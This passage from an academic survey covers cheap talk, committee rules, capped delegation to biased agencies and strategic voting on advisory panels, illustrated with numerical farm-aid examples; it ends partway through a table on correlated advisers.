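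The floor can ask each expert about the direction at right angles to that expert's bias, even if the biases do not line up with the two parts of the bill. The two answers locate θ as long as the two biases do not lie on a single line.

The experts answer different questions, so their reports cannot contradict each other, and the floor needs no punishments. The experts also gain little from colluding. Both would prefer a bill with payments of 0.5 and unplanted land of 0.8 to the floor's choice. But once the conservation member had inflated the payment figure, the farm member would do best to break the deal and report the true figure for land.

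Battaglini suggests that a legislature could use this when dividing subjects among committees, by giving a committee control over the part of policy on which its wishes match the legislature's. An observer who saw the legislature accept every proposal might think the committee was in charge, even though the legislature had assigned it a subject on which it would propose what the legislature wanted.

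His own example is the House's 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, in which the car industry and environmental groups knew more than the members did. Environmentalists presented evidence on health and said little about jobs, while the industry argued almost entirely about the economy. The example shows that real policies have several dimensions, but it does not show the mechanism at work. In the model, the House would have relied on each side for the facts that side had no reason to misrepresent, and those may well have been the facts that side left out.

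The mechanism fails if the experts' biases lie on one line, as they do when one wants more of exactly what the other wants less of. When the biases lie almost on one line, full revelation is still possible in theory, but a small error in either report can move policy a long way. The floor must also know the direction of each bias to ask the right questions.

Battaglini's method can also fail when the feasible policies are limited. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the example of a fixed budget divided between education, the military and health care. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. Suppose the correct shares are 50 per cent for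 education and 40 per cent for the military. If the left-wing analyst instead reports 60 per cent for the military, the two figures add up to 110 per cent of the budget. The policymaker must then choose another division without knowing who lied, and again has to interpret conflicting reports.

In this case the policymaker can solve the problem by asking both analysts for a complete budget, adopting the lower figure for education and the lower figure for the military, and spending the rest on health. Neither analyst can then get more for a favoured programme by lying. Meyer and colleagues call the general version of this approach the "min rule". It responds mildly to small discrepancies between the reports, and it produces full revelation whenever any rule with that property can.

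The solution requires a policy that both analysts dislike, here a budget that goes entirely to health. Baron and Meirowitz (2001), in *Relations between Fully-Revealing Equilibria of Multiple-Sender Signaling and Screening Models*, identified a similar condition, which requires a punishment that the experts dislike in every state but that the principal would want in some state, since otherwise the threat would not be credible. If one analyst wanted more for education and the other wanted less, no budget would punish both. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation is still possible in such cases when the biases are small, but not when they are large. The condition is harder to meet when the experts' motives are uncertain, because the response must then deter lying for every direction the biases might take, as Meyer and colleagues show.

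Battaglini's result implies that the distance between a committee and the floor is an incomplete measure of how much the floor can learn. Two extreme committees with different concerns may inform the floor better than two moderate ones with the same concern. How extreme the committees are still matters, because real budgets have limits and experts' motives are often unclear.

### A biased committee as a go-between

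In all these models the committee members know θ. Ambrus and colleagues suppose instead that only a lobbyist knows it. The floor first chooses the committee's bias and the rule for amendments. The lobbyist then talks to the committee, which sends a bill to the floor. Ambrus and colleagues assume that the status quo is so bad that the floor will pass any bill under a closed rule, so a closed rule in effect lets the committee decide.

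A floor that talked directly to a farm lobbyist with a bias of 0.1 would lose 0.031. It can do better with a closed rule and a committee that shares the lobbyist's bias. The lobbyist then has no reason to mislead the committee and reveals θ exactly, so the committee proposes θ + 0.1 and the floor loses only 0.01. This could explain why a chamber would choose a biased committee, which Gilligan and Krehbiel's model of a single committee does not explain.

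As the lobbyist becomes more extreme, a fully sympathetic committee costs the floor too much. The best arrangement changes as follows:

| Lobbyist's bias | Best rule | Best committee |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/6 | Closed | Same bias as the lobbyist |
| 1/6 to about 0.32 | Closed | Between the floor and the lobbyist |
| About 0.32 to ½ | Open | Biased against the lobbyist |
| Above ½ | Makes no difference with an unbiased committee | No committee can obtain information |

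The third row is surprising. A lobbyist with a bias of 0.35 is above the limit of ¼ for useful direct advice. If the lobbyist said "low" when θ was below 0.1 and "high" otherwise, the floor would respond to "low" with 0.05, far less than the lobbyist ever wants.

If a fiscally conservative committee with a bias of −0.1 sits between the lobbyist and the floor, it always forwards a "low" report but changes a "high" report to "low" one time in six. A "low" report from the committee is therefore weaker evidence of a low state, so the floor responds to it with 0.35 instead of 0.05, and to "high" with 0.55. When θ is exactly 0.1, the lobbyist wants 0.45, halfway between the two policies. For any lower state, the lobbyist prefers 0.35 and so reports "low".

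The committee also has no reason to depart from this pattern. After a "high" report from the lobbyist, it expects θ to be 0.55 and wants 0.45, so it does not mind which report it sends. Ambrus and colleagues note that the committee need not be exactly indifferent, because slight uncertainty about its preferences would have the same effect. The committee would know which report it wanted to send, but its choice would look random to the floor.

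The floor's loss falls only modestly, from 0.083 with no information to 0.076, compared with 0.082 under the best closed rule. As *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) recounts, Goltsman and colleagues proved that even an ideal neutral mediator cannot reduce the floor's loss below b(1 − b)/3, where b is now the lobbyist's bias. The conservative committee reaches that limit while pursuing its own interests.

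If this account is right, a committee's bias alone does not determine which rule it should receive. A committee close to the floor could suit a closed rule if the lobbyist is nearly unbiased, or an open rule if the lobbyist is very biased. Ambrus and colleagues think this may help explain why studies of committee bias and restrictive rules disagree. Their model predicts that a well-chosen committee will never be more biased than the lobbyist it deals with, which fits Poole and Rosenthal's finding that lobbyists tend to be more extreme than committee members. A proper test would require better measures of both committees' and lobbyists' preferences.

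## Agencies: how much discretion to give a biased expert

An agency's regulation, unlike a committee's bill, can usually take effect without a majority vote on the floor. Once a law lets the Secretary of Agriculture set payment rates, for example, the Secretary's choice stands unless someone undoes it, so the legislature has to decide in advance which choices to allow.

The economist Bengt Holmström formalized this problem in work published between 1977 and 1984. The legislature fixes a set of permitted policies. The agency then learns θ and picks the permitted policy closest to its own ideal point, θ + b. The agency sends no messages, and the legislature cannot use payments to influence its choice.

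With no limits, an agency with b = 0.1 always spends $1 billion more than the legislature would. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) calls such a gap between what a legislature wants and what it gets "bureaucratic drift." The legislature loses b², or 0.01, in every state. This loss is entirely distributional, because the policy always moves one-for-one with θ.

### Why the best limit is a cap

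Suppose the law caps aid at 0.95. The agency wants more than that whenever θ is above 0.85, and then sets aid at the cap. The average state in those cases is 0.925, so the legislature would prefer a slightly lower cap. That cap would also bind in a few more states, but it would change little there because the agency already wanted almost exactly 0.95.

The legislature should keep lowering the cap until it equals the average state in which the agency hits it. For a cap c, the agency hits it when θ is above c − b, so the condition is

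c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

At b = 0.1 the cap is 0.9, or $9 billion. The agency hits it when θ is above 0.8, and the average θ in that range is 0.9. In the 80 per cent of cases where θ is lower, the legislature still loses 0.01. In the top 20 per cent, the error runs evenly from $1 billion too much to $1 billion too little, for an average loss of 0.0033. The average loss overall is 0.0087, and for any bias up to ½ it is b² − 4b³/3.

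A minimum would not help, since this agency never wants to spend too little. Banning a middle range would not help either. If the law ruled out everything between 0.4 and 0.6, an agency that wanted 0.45 would take 0.4 and one that wanted 0.55 would take 0.6. The agency would still overspend by $1 billion on average, and the policy would fit the state less well. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Kováč and Mylovanov with the general proof that, for a constant bias and a well-behaved distribution of states, an unbroken range of permitted policies beats every alternative, including lotteries.

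The cap falls as the bias grows, from 0.7 at b = 0.3 to 0.5 at b = ½. With a cap of 0.5, the agency would choose 0.5 in every state, so it has no discretion left.

### Why handing over authority beats listening

The table compares five arrangements for an expert with a bias of 0.1.

| Arrangement | Informational loss | Distributional loss | Principal's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, policy of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
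| Cheap talk, as under an open rule | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Closed rule with a status quo of 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Full delegation | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Delegation with a cap of 0.9 | 0.0023 | 0.0064 | 0.0087 |

With cheap talk, the principal learns only whether θ is above or below 0.3. Under a closed rule, the principal learns θ exactly in 60 per cent of cases, but the average policy leans towards the expert's preference.

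Full delegation removes the remaining informational loss. A closed rule is in effect delegation with a veto, because the floor can still reject the bill and keep the status quo. The threat of rejection leads the committee to propose the same large bill for a range of states. Under full delegation the expert doesn't face that threat, so it chooses its preferred policy, which changes with θ exactly as the floor's does. The cap slightly reduces this responsiveness at the top of the scale in return for less overspending.

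Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, established the general result that a principal does better by handing over control than by listening to the expert's advice, provided that their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

In the uniform case, the principal should let the expert decide whenever the expert could say anything useful, which requires a bias b below ¼. Two-message cheap talk gives the principal an expected loss of b² + 1/48, which is 1/48 more than full delegation, and cheap talk with more messages still does worse than delegation. Full delegation also beats ignoring the expert up to a bias of about 0.29.

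The expert also gains from delegation. An expert with b = 0.1 loses 0.041 under cheap talk, 0.003 under the cap and nothing under full delegation, so an agency has no reason to prefer advising.

*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. For some levels of disagreement, the minister does better by listening this way than by delegating. At least in the uniform case, this result depends on leaving the delegate unrestrained. At a bias of b = 0.3, the principal's loss is 0.090 under full delegation and 0.070 with an ideal mediator, but only 0.054 under delegation with a cap of 0.7. Capped delegation gives a smaller loss than the ideal mediator at every bias below ½.

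### When the legislature does not know the odds

To set the cap at 1 − b, a legislature must know how biased the agency is and how likely each state is, and it may know neither when a programme is new.

He and colleagues drop the second assumption. Their principal knows that θ lies between 0 and 1 but not which values are likely, so it judges each rule by the loss in the worst state. If the principal must choose one fixed set of policies, it can do no better than full delegation when the agency's bias b is at most ½, and its worst loss is then b². For larger biases, it should fix the policy at ½. Partial discretion offers little benefit because any fixed set that lets the agency respond to θ leads, in some state, to a policy that differs from the principal's ideal by at least b.

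The cap passes this test. With b = 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, the loss never exceeds 0.01, the same worst case as under full delegation. With a cap of 0.8, the loss would be 0.04 if θ turned out to be 1. A legislature that doubts its own forecasts can therefore keep the cap at 1 − b, but has reason not to set it lower.

When the agency's bias is large, the legislature can lower its worst expected loss by randomizing. With b = ½, full delegation and a fixed policy both have a worst loss of 0.25. Suppose the legislature instead fixes the policy at 0.25 with probability one-third, and otherwise lets the agency choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The worst expected loss falls to 0.1875, because the fixed policy does well in low states and the range does well in high ones.

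The best rule he and his colleagues found reduces it further, to about 0.167. The agency can always choose a default policy of about 0.41, but it can never choose anything between 0.41 and 0.59. Sometimes it can also choose from a range above 0.59, whose limits the legislature draws at random. The gap gets the agency to accept the default. When θ is 0, the agency wants 0.5, which is equally far from 0.41 and 0.59, so it accepts 0.41. If it could choose 0.45, it would do that instead.

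The rule also works when the legislature knows only the largest bias the agency might have. If it designs the rule for that bias, the guarantee holds for any smaller one. In practice, the legislature should let the agency run a standard programme freely but set a substantial hurdle before it can do anything much larger. The case for the lottery is weak when agencies are fairly moderate. At b = 0.1, the lottery improves the worst case by about one part in 8,000, and a law that drew an agency's powers by lot would be hard to defend for so small a gain.

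If the legislature does not know which way the delegate leans, it needs a minimum as well as a cap. Laussel and Long (2019) reach this conclusion for voters who write a constitution before they know which politician will hold office. They also find that the permitted range should widen as the state of the world becomes harder to predict.

Public forecasts can change an agency's bias. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, a spending agency wants an especially large budget when the economic outlook is good, so an official forecast reveals how far the agency and the treasury will disagree. Suppose good news would imply a bias of 0.2 and bad news a bias of 0. If the treasury adjusts its cap to whatever news is public, its expected loss from the conflict is 0.015 when the forecast is published and 0.009 when both sides know only the average bias. If good news would instead imply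 a bias of 0.6, publication is better, with a loss of 0.042 rather than 0.054, because the treasury then knows when to take discretion away. These figures leave out the forecast's direct value for setting the budget.

All these models address how to delegate one kind of decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a paper on AI agents, examines when a principal should be willing to delegate every decision. Delegating everything requires complete trust in the agent's beliefs if the two share the same values, and near-perfect alignment if they do not.

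### Can the legislature leave the agency alone?

Delegation has the same weakness as the closed rule, because the legislature can infer θ from the agency's choice and then overrule that choice. If agencies expect this, their regulations become cheap talk, and at b = 0.1 the legislature's loss rises back to 0.031.

Overriding an agency is harder than revoking a House rule, because a new US law must pass both chambers and then get either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A legislature may also hold back to protect its dealings with later agencies. Overriding an agency with b = 0.1 gains the legislature 0.01 once. If later agencies responded by offering only cheap talk, the legislature would lose about 0.022 more in every later period. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study this kind of repeated relationship, in which one lasting principal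 deals with a series of agents. When the bias is small, the best arrangement the principal can sustain is Holmström's cap, which delegates decisions up to a threshold.

The complexity of a subject can also solve the problem, as it can for a committee's bill. In *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, Callander (2008) calls expertise "invertible" if a single recommendation turns a layperson into an expert, as it does in the standard models. When expertise is not fully invertible, a legislature can leave an agency alone even without a reputation to protect or a slow legislative process.

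An example shows why this protects the agency. Suppose the agency's regulation produces an outcome 0.1 above the legislature's ideal point. If the legislature changes the regulation by d, it lowers the expected outcome by d but adds uncertainty with variance vd. Its expected loss is then (0.1 − d)² + vd. If v is 0.02, the subject is fairly simple, and the legislature changes the regulation by 0.09, which brings the expected outcome close to its ideal point. If v is 0.2 or more, the added uncertainty from even a small change outweighs the benefit of a closer expected outcome, so the legislature leaves the regulation alone.

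This fits Callander's prediction that legislatures can delegate only issues that are complex enough. The threshold in the example is v = 2b, so a more biased agency is safe from interference only if its subject is more complex. Callander and Lambert (2016), in *Communication in a Complicated World*, develop the idea with Brownian motion, a randomly wandering path on which knowing one point reveals little about distant ones.

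The agency may break its side of the bargain too. In Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, a bureaucrat can exceed the legal limits, but doing so lowers its payoff. If exceeding a cap of 0.9 lowers the payoff of an agency with b = 0.1 by 0.01, the agency will respect the cap only until θ reaches 0.9. Above that, it wants a policy above 1.0 and will exceed the cap. How well a cap works therefore depends partly on the courts that enforce it. Gailmard's legislature can also investigate the subject before it delegates, which makes it less dependent on the bureaucrat.

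### How discretion attracts officials who care

Holmström assumes that the agency already knows θ. In practice, an official has to spend years learning a subject such as crop insurance, and much of that knowledge is worth little outside the department. An official who acquires it may then lose the job, or see the legislature use it for policies the official dislikes.

Gailmard and Patty (2007) model this risk in *Slackers and Zealots*. Officials are either zealots, who care about policy, or slackers, who care only about pay. A private job pays more than a second term in government, and the legislature cannot reward expertise with money. Its only tool is discretion, which it sets after seeing whether an official has become an expert.

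Slackers never learn the subject, and they leave after the first term. Zealots may learn and stay, but only if expertise brings them enough control over policy. The legislature gives no control to officials who have not learned, because they know no more than it does and would use that control to move policy toward their own preferences.

Job security encourages officials to learn because it gives them longer to benefit from their expertise. Suppose a zealot has a bias of 0.1, works under a cap of 0.9 and faces a cost of 0.12 to learn the subject. Expertise is worth about 0.081 to this official in the first term, which is less than the cost. In a second term it is worth about 0.091, since the legislature gives discretion only to experts. Ignoring pay and possible successors, the official will learn if the chance of keeping the job is above about 43 per cent.

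Gailmard and Patty use this to defend civil service tenure, which many critics consider inefficient. A system that replaced officials after each election could hire equally able people and still end up with less expertise. Higher pay is a limited substitute because, if the government outbid private employers, slackers would stay too, and they would still not learn.

The drawback of using discretion to attract experts is that they all have an agenda. The legislature can have these experts, an outcome Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence", or clerks who carry out a fixed policy, but it cannot have neutral experts unless the zealots happen to agree with it. Gailmard and Patty cite research by Aberbach and Rockman, who found that even late in the Reagan administration career officials were much more liberal and Democratic than the Congress of the 2000s. This finding supports the idea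 that officials' views differ from legislators', but not the claim that discretion attracted those officials.

Clerks are sometimes the better choice. If the right policy is easy to predict, the legislature gains little from expertise and should give no discretion. A larger supply of zealots can also make each of them less willing to learn, since an official who leaves can hope that another zealot will do the work.

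### When a legislature should prefer an ally

Political scientists often assume the ally principle, that a principal gives more discretion to agents whose preferences are closer to its own. Holmström's problem supports it, since the agency can use the range from 0.1 to 0.9 when b = 0.1 but only the range from 0.3 to 0.7 when b = 0.3. The legislature also loses more as the bias rises, so it would choose the closest agency available if all agencies knew θ.

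The last condition is important. An unbiased agency that can tell only whether θ is above or below 0.5 leaves the legislature with a loss of 0.021. The loss is less than half as large with a capped agency that has a bias of 0.1 but knows θ exactly.

When expertise takes effort to acquire, a legislature can do better with a biased agency than with an equally able unbiased one, which reverses the ally principle. Suppose learning θ lowers an agency's payoff by 0.087, and the legislature will set the policy at 0.5 if the agency does not learn. Before subtracting that effort, an unbiased agency would gain 0.083 from learning, so it does not learn. An agency with a bias of 0.1 dislikes the policy of 0.5 more and would gain 0.091, so it learns. The legislature loses 0.083 with the unbiased agency and 0.0087 with the biased one.

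Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, worked out which results depend on which assumptions. They found that surprisingly few depend on the legislature disliking risk, which many scholars had thought was the reason legislatures delegate. In the farm example, a legislature that cares only about the average size of its error still delegates, because it expects to miss by 0.1 under full delegation and by 0.25 when it picks 0.5 itself.

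Far more results depend on the assumption that uncertainty is fixed, meaning that the same unknown θ affects every policy equally. An expert then understands all policies or none. Actual agencies may know an existing programme well but know little about its alternatives. An ally who is unsure how a policy will turn out can therefore be a worse choice than an agency with more distant preferences that has run it for years. Bendor and Meirowitz also extend the theory to cover monitoring, commitment, the cost of specialization and agencies that answer to more than one principal.

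The ally principle can also fail when only a few states are possible. Suppose the fall in farm income can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the law permits only those three amounts of aid. An agency with a bias of 0.2 will choose correctly every time, because the next amount up is too far from what it wants. The legislature therefore gains nothing by replacing it with an agency whose bias is 0.1. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann 2009) shows that at intermediate levels of bias the principle fails for small changes in bias. As the number of possible states grows, the best set of permitted policies approaches Holmström's.

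The legal scholars Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, object that public law treats the ally principle as an axiom despite many historical counterexamples. The models suggest that an agent with closer preferences is better when the candidates are equally informed and would work equally hard to learn more, but real candidates seldom match on both.

### Committee or agency?

Instead of delegating to an agency, Congress can have a committee write the details into the law. In their 1999 book *Delegating Powers*, the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran explain that Congress chooses by weighing the "internal policy production costs of the committee system" against the "external costs of delegation" (quoted in *Subdelegating Powers*).

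When a legislature makes policy itself, the drawbacks include hearings, staff and floor time, and the losses from relying on a biased committee. If it delegates to an agency instead, it faces bureaucratic drift and has to monitor the agency. Epstein and O'Halloran compare this choice to that of a company deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier.

Under the loss formulas, for example, Congress loses 0.007 if it relies on a committee with a bias of 0.02 under an open rule, and 0.0087 if it delegates to a capped agency with a bias of 0.1. Congress should then write the details itself, unless the committee's work uses up more than the difference. If the agency's bias is only 0.05, the loss from delegation falls to 0.0023 and Congress should delegate. If the committee's bias is 0.1, Congress loses 0.031 under an open rule and should delegate to either agency.

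So the amount of discretion depends on the committee as well as the agency. If the relevant committee becomes more extreme, an agency might gain power even though its own views haven't changed. Epstein and O'Halloran also expect Congress to delegate more on complex subjects, where committees find it harder to get the details right. They expect more delegation, too, when the president's party controls Congress, since the president appoints the heads of most agencies. Statistical studies of statutes test these predictions.

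Epstein and O'Halloran describe what suits Congress, which may not suit the public. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet (2024), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making*, ask how society should divide policy between the legislature and the executive when policymakers are biased and polarized. They would assign an issue to the legislature when bias is small compared with polarization, and to the executive when bias is large.

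Legislators may also delegate for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as avoiding blame. *Subdelegating Powers* quotes the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who called the bureaucracy a "convenient lightning rod" for public frustration. A member of Congress who expects farm payments to disappoint someone may prefer that the Secretary of Agriculture set them, even if the committee knows just as much.

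## Panels of advisers: voting rules and strategic votes

In the models so far, the experts knew θ exactly, and the difficulty was getting them to reveal it. Each member of an advisory panel usually knows only part of the answer. Even if all the members want what the principal wants, the panel's voting rule affects how much of their knowledge reaches the principal.

Suppose the Secretary of Agriculture must decide whether to pay emergency aid, which is right only if the coming fall in farm income is severe. A severe fall and a mild one are equally likely. Each adviser studies separate evidence, which points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and votes yes or no. If three advisers follow their evidence, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. That probability rises to 0.837 with five such advisers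 and 0.922 with eleven.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. He concluded that a large enough jury could be right with "as great a probability as one wishes" (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026, *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*). The theorem assumes that members are right more than half the time, make independent errors and vote as their own evidence suggests. If each adviser were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three would be right 35 per cent of the time, and a larger panel would be right even less often.

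### When an honest vote is a mistake

In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), Austen-Smith and Banks challenged the assumption that members vote as their own evidence suggests. A vote matters only when it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the panel's decision given how the others vote. A rational adviser therefore votes as if the vote were pivotal, and takes into account what that would imply about the others' evidence. They showed that honest voting by everyone can fail to be an equilibrium even when all the members want the same thing.

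If the Secretary pays aid only when all three advisers on the panel vote yes, an adviser whose own evidence points to a mild fall is pivotal only when the other two vote yes. If those two vote honestly, two of the three pieces of evidence point to a severe fall. The probability of that pattern is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the fall is severe and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if it is mild. The fall is therefore severe with probability 0.147/0.210, or 70 per cent, so the adviser should vote yes despite their own evidence.

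The three advisers cannot all vote yes regardless of their evidence in equilibrium, because a yes vote would then reveal nothing and each adviser would do better to vote according to their own evidence. In the equilibrium where all three use the same strategy, an adviser whose evidence favours no votes yes about 31 per cent of the time. At that rate, the others' yes votes are just weak enough as evidence to leave that adviser indifferent between voting yes and no.

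Majority rule can cause the same problem. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues illustrate it in *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) with a vote on epidemic restrictions. Each voter sees a "high risk" signal 90 per cent of the time when the risk is high, but also 60 per cent of the time when it is low. With three voters and even prior odds, a voter is pivotal when the other two have seen opposite signals. Low signals are rare when the risk is high, so in that case even a voter who has seen a high signal should put the chance of high risk at only 36 per cent and vote against restrictions.

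### How unanimity can increase wrongful convictions

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that strategic voting can undo the protection that lawyers have long said unanimous juries give innocent defendants. They also showed that the risk of convicting an innocent person may rise with jury size.

The table illustrates this with the aid panel. A "wrong yes" is a vote to pay aid when the fall is mild, the equivalent of convicting an innocent person. A "wrong no" is a refusal to pay when the fall is severe. The strategic figures are for the equilibrium in which all members behave alike.

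| Panel size | Majority rule, either error | Unanimity, honest votes, wrong yes | Unanimity, strategic votes, wrong yes | Unanimity, strategic votes, wrong no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.178 | 0.488 |
| 11 | 0.078 | under 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.478 |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | 0.227 | 0.470 |

With three members, unanimity still produces fewer wrong approvals than majority rule, but with five it produces more wrong approvals and more wrong rejections. As the panel grows, being pivotal implies that more colleagues voted yes, so advisers become more willing to vote yes against their own evidence. With eleven members, those whose evidence favours rejection vote yes about 81 per cent of the time.

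These advisers consider the two errors equally bad, but jurors in a criminal trial presumably do not. If members want the panel to approve only when they are at least 90 per cent sure, a very large panel that must be unanimous wrongly approves 0.5 per cent of the time but misses about 90 per cent of severe falls. A large panel that requires a fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity makes almost no errors of either kind. Feddersen and Pesendorfer suggested combining a larger jury with a supermajority rule.

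The result also depends on how strong a single piece of evidence can be. Under unanimity, the member with the strongest evidence for a no vote in effect decides the case. In the example, that evidence is never more than 70 per cent reliable, so enough yes votes can always outweigh it. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a large jury bound by unanimity does reach the right verdict if a juror's evidence for acquittal can be arbitrarily strong. For instance, a juror who noticed a watertight alibi would vote to acquit whatever the other jurors thought.

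### The best number of votes

If the members have the same preferences, the principal can avoid strategic voting by choosing the right threshold. In *On Optimal Voting Rules with Homogeneous Preferences* (Costinot and Kartik 2005), the best rule is the one under which honest votes produce the decision everyone would want if all the evidence were public. Nobody gains by voting strategically under that rule, because honesty already gives every member the best available outcome. The principal should therefore choose the same rule whether the members are naive, strategic or a mixture.

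For advisers who are each right with probability p, every yes signal multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p) and every no signal divides them by the same amount. If k of n signals say yes and the two answers were equally likely at the start, the odds are

(p/(1 − p))^(2k − n).

Only the lead of yes over no matters. The table gives the number of yes votes that a panel of twelve should require.

| Accuracy of each member | To be at least 90 per cent sure | To be at least 99 per cent sure |
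|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 8 |

So unanimity is sometimes the right rule, when the evidence is weak and a wrong yes would be very harmful. It is also right for the three voters in the epidemic example. The chance of high risk is 36 per cent if two of the three signals are high, and it rises above half only if all three are. If everyone votes honestly, switching from majority rule to unanimity cuts the overall error rate from 34 to 24 per cent.

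Some members may deserve more weight than others. If one adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 70 per cent, the panel should follow the first even when both of the others disagree, because a majority vote of the three would be right only 87 per cent of the time.

Costinot and Kartik conclude that strategic voting matters for the choice of rule mainly when members' preferences differ or are uncertain. But a principal who doesn't know how good the evidence is could set the wrong threshold, and members who recognised the mistake would then have a reason to vote strategically.

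### Talking before the vote

Real juries and panels talk before they vote, and when a jury cannot agree, the trial usually ends in a mistrial rather than an acquittal. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added each of these features separately to the model. In both cases he found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity performs better than any other rule.

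The possibility of a mistrial changes when an adviser is pivotal. Suppose the three advisers must agree on either answer, and a new panel replaces them if they split. An adviser whose evidence favours no is now pivotal both when the others vote yes and when they vote no. The second case is more likely (0.37 against 0.21), and a yes vote there would block a decision that is probably right. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium, however burdensome it is to convene another panel. A panel splits 63 per cent of the time, but the eventual answer is wrong only 7 per cent of the time, after an average of about eight advisers have served. A single majority vote among nine would be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

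If the three advisers instead share their evidence before voting, and two of the three pieces support a yes vote, all of them will think a severe fall 70 per cent likely. They will all vote yes, including the one whose own evidence supported a no vote. A unanimous panel then makes the same decisions as a majority of honest voters.

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) took this further by allowing any form of discussion and any mix of preferences. It proved that every rule short of unanimity then has the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. Members can agree on a decision during discussion and then all vote for it. No single vote is then pivotal, so nobody gains by voting differently, whether the rule requires seven or eleven of twelve votes. Under unanimity, a single member can still block the decision, so only some of these outcomes remain possible.

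The theorem compares the outcomes that are possible under different rules but doesn't predict which one a panel will reach, so two panels with different rules could still settle on different outcomes from the same set. Discussion also cannot guarantee honesty, because members decide what to reveal based on how they expect the panel to use it.

In an example adapted from Gerardi and Yariv, four advisers on farm aid each receive a signal that is right three-quarters of the time. Two eager advisers want aid if a severe fall is more than 40 per cent likely, and two cautious ones want it only above 60 per cent. If exactly two of the four signals point to a severe fall, the probability is 50 per cent, so the eager advisers want aid and the cautious ones do not.

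Suppose aid needs three votes. If everyone else reports honestly, an eager adviser with evidence against aid gains by claiming to have evidence for it. If there are really two yes signals, the lie makes them look like three and persuades the two cautious advisers. If there is really only one, the lie makes it look like two, and aid still fails. Lowering the requirement to two votes doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because a cautious adviser then gains by hiding evidence for aid.

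Coughlan found that members tell the truth in a straw poll only if their preferences are close enough. Uncertainty about preferences makes truth-telling harder. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) finds that truthful discussion is possible only if members of every preference type are optimistic that most of the group shares their type. Gerardi and Yariv describe work by Austen-Smith and Feddersen on three-member committees whose preferences are private. Members of these committees share more information and make fewer errors when they talk before a majority vote than before one that requires unanimity. Feddersen told Chen (*Judging the Jury Vote*, 2002) that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

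Disagreement causes less trouble in a very large group. Han and colleagues study a poll followed by a binding vote, in an electorate where some voters always want one option and others want whichever suits the facts. With enough voters, the poll leaves little doubt about the facts, so voters whose choice depends on them agree even if they would have needed different amounts of evidence. They can report their signals in the poll and then vote for the option its result supports. An advisory panel of ten or twelve is too small to rely on this effect.

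### Advisers who all lean the same way

A panel's members may agree with each other but disagree with the principal. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter 2024) gives an example with nine advisers whose signals are right two-thirds of the time. The advisers want a yes if there are at least three yes signals, but the principal wants one only if there are at least five. If the principal requires five yes votes, an adviser with a no signal is pivotal only when exactly four others vote yes. If the others vote honestly, there are then four yes signals, which is enough for the adviser, who therefore votes yes despite the no signal.

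Kattwinkel and Winter prove that the principal's best rule is to accept only when the number of yes votes is neither too low nor too high. Suppose the principal considers wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a proposal equally bad, and the advisers want it accepted whenever acceptance has more than a 6 per cent chance of being right. The best rule then accepts with five to eight yes votes, accepts about 96 per cent of the time with four, and always rejects with nine. A dishonest yes could therefore turn eight votes into nine and defeat the proposal. The principal makes the right decision 79 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent under the advisers' preferred rule and 86 per cent if it could see the signals itself.

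The Talmud contains a similar rule, under which a court acquitted a capital defendant if the judges voted unanimously to convict. A modern principal would find it hard to commit to such a rule, because after nine honest yes votes it would have to say no despite being almost certain that yes was right. A closed rule and a cap on an agency have the same commitment problem. The advisers could also defeat the rule by agreeing beforehand that one of them would always vote no.

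### When advisers make the same mistakes

Advisers who rely on the same crop forecast will tend to be wrong together. The effect is easiest to calculate when they report numbers and the principal takes the average. Suppose each estimate of θ has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is

s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

With m independent advisers it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal shows that n correlated advisers are worth

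m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten advisers with r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. If each has a typical error of $1 billion, averaging ten independent estimates reduces it to about $320 million, but with r = 0.5 it falls only to about $740 million.

| Number of advisers | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
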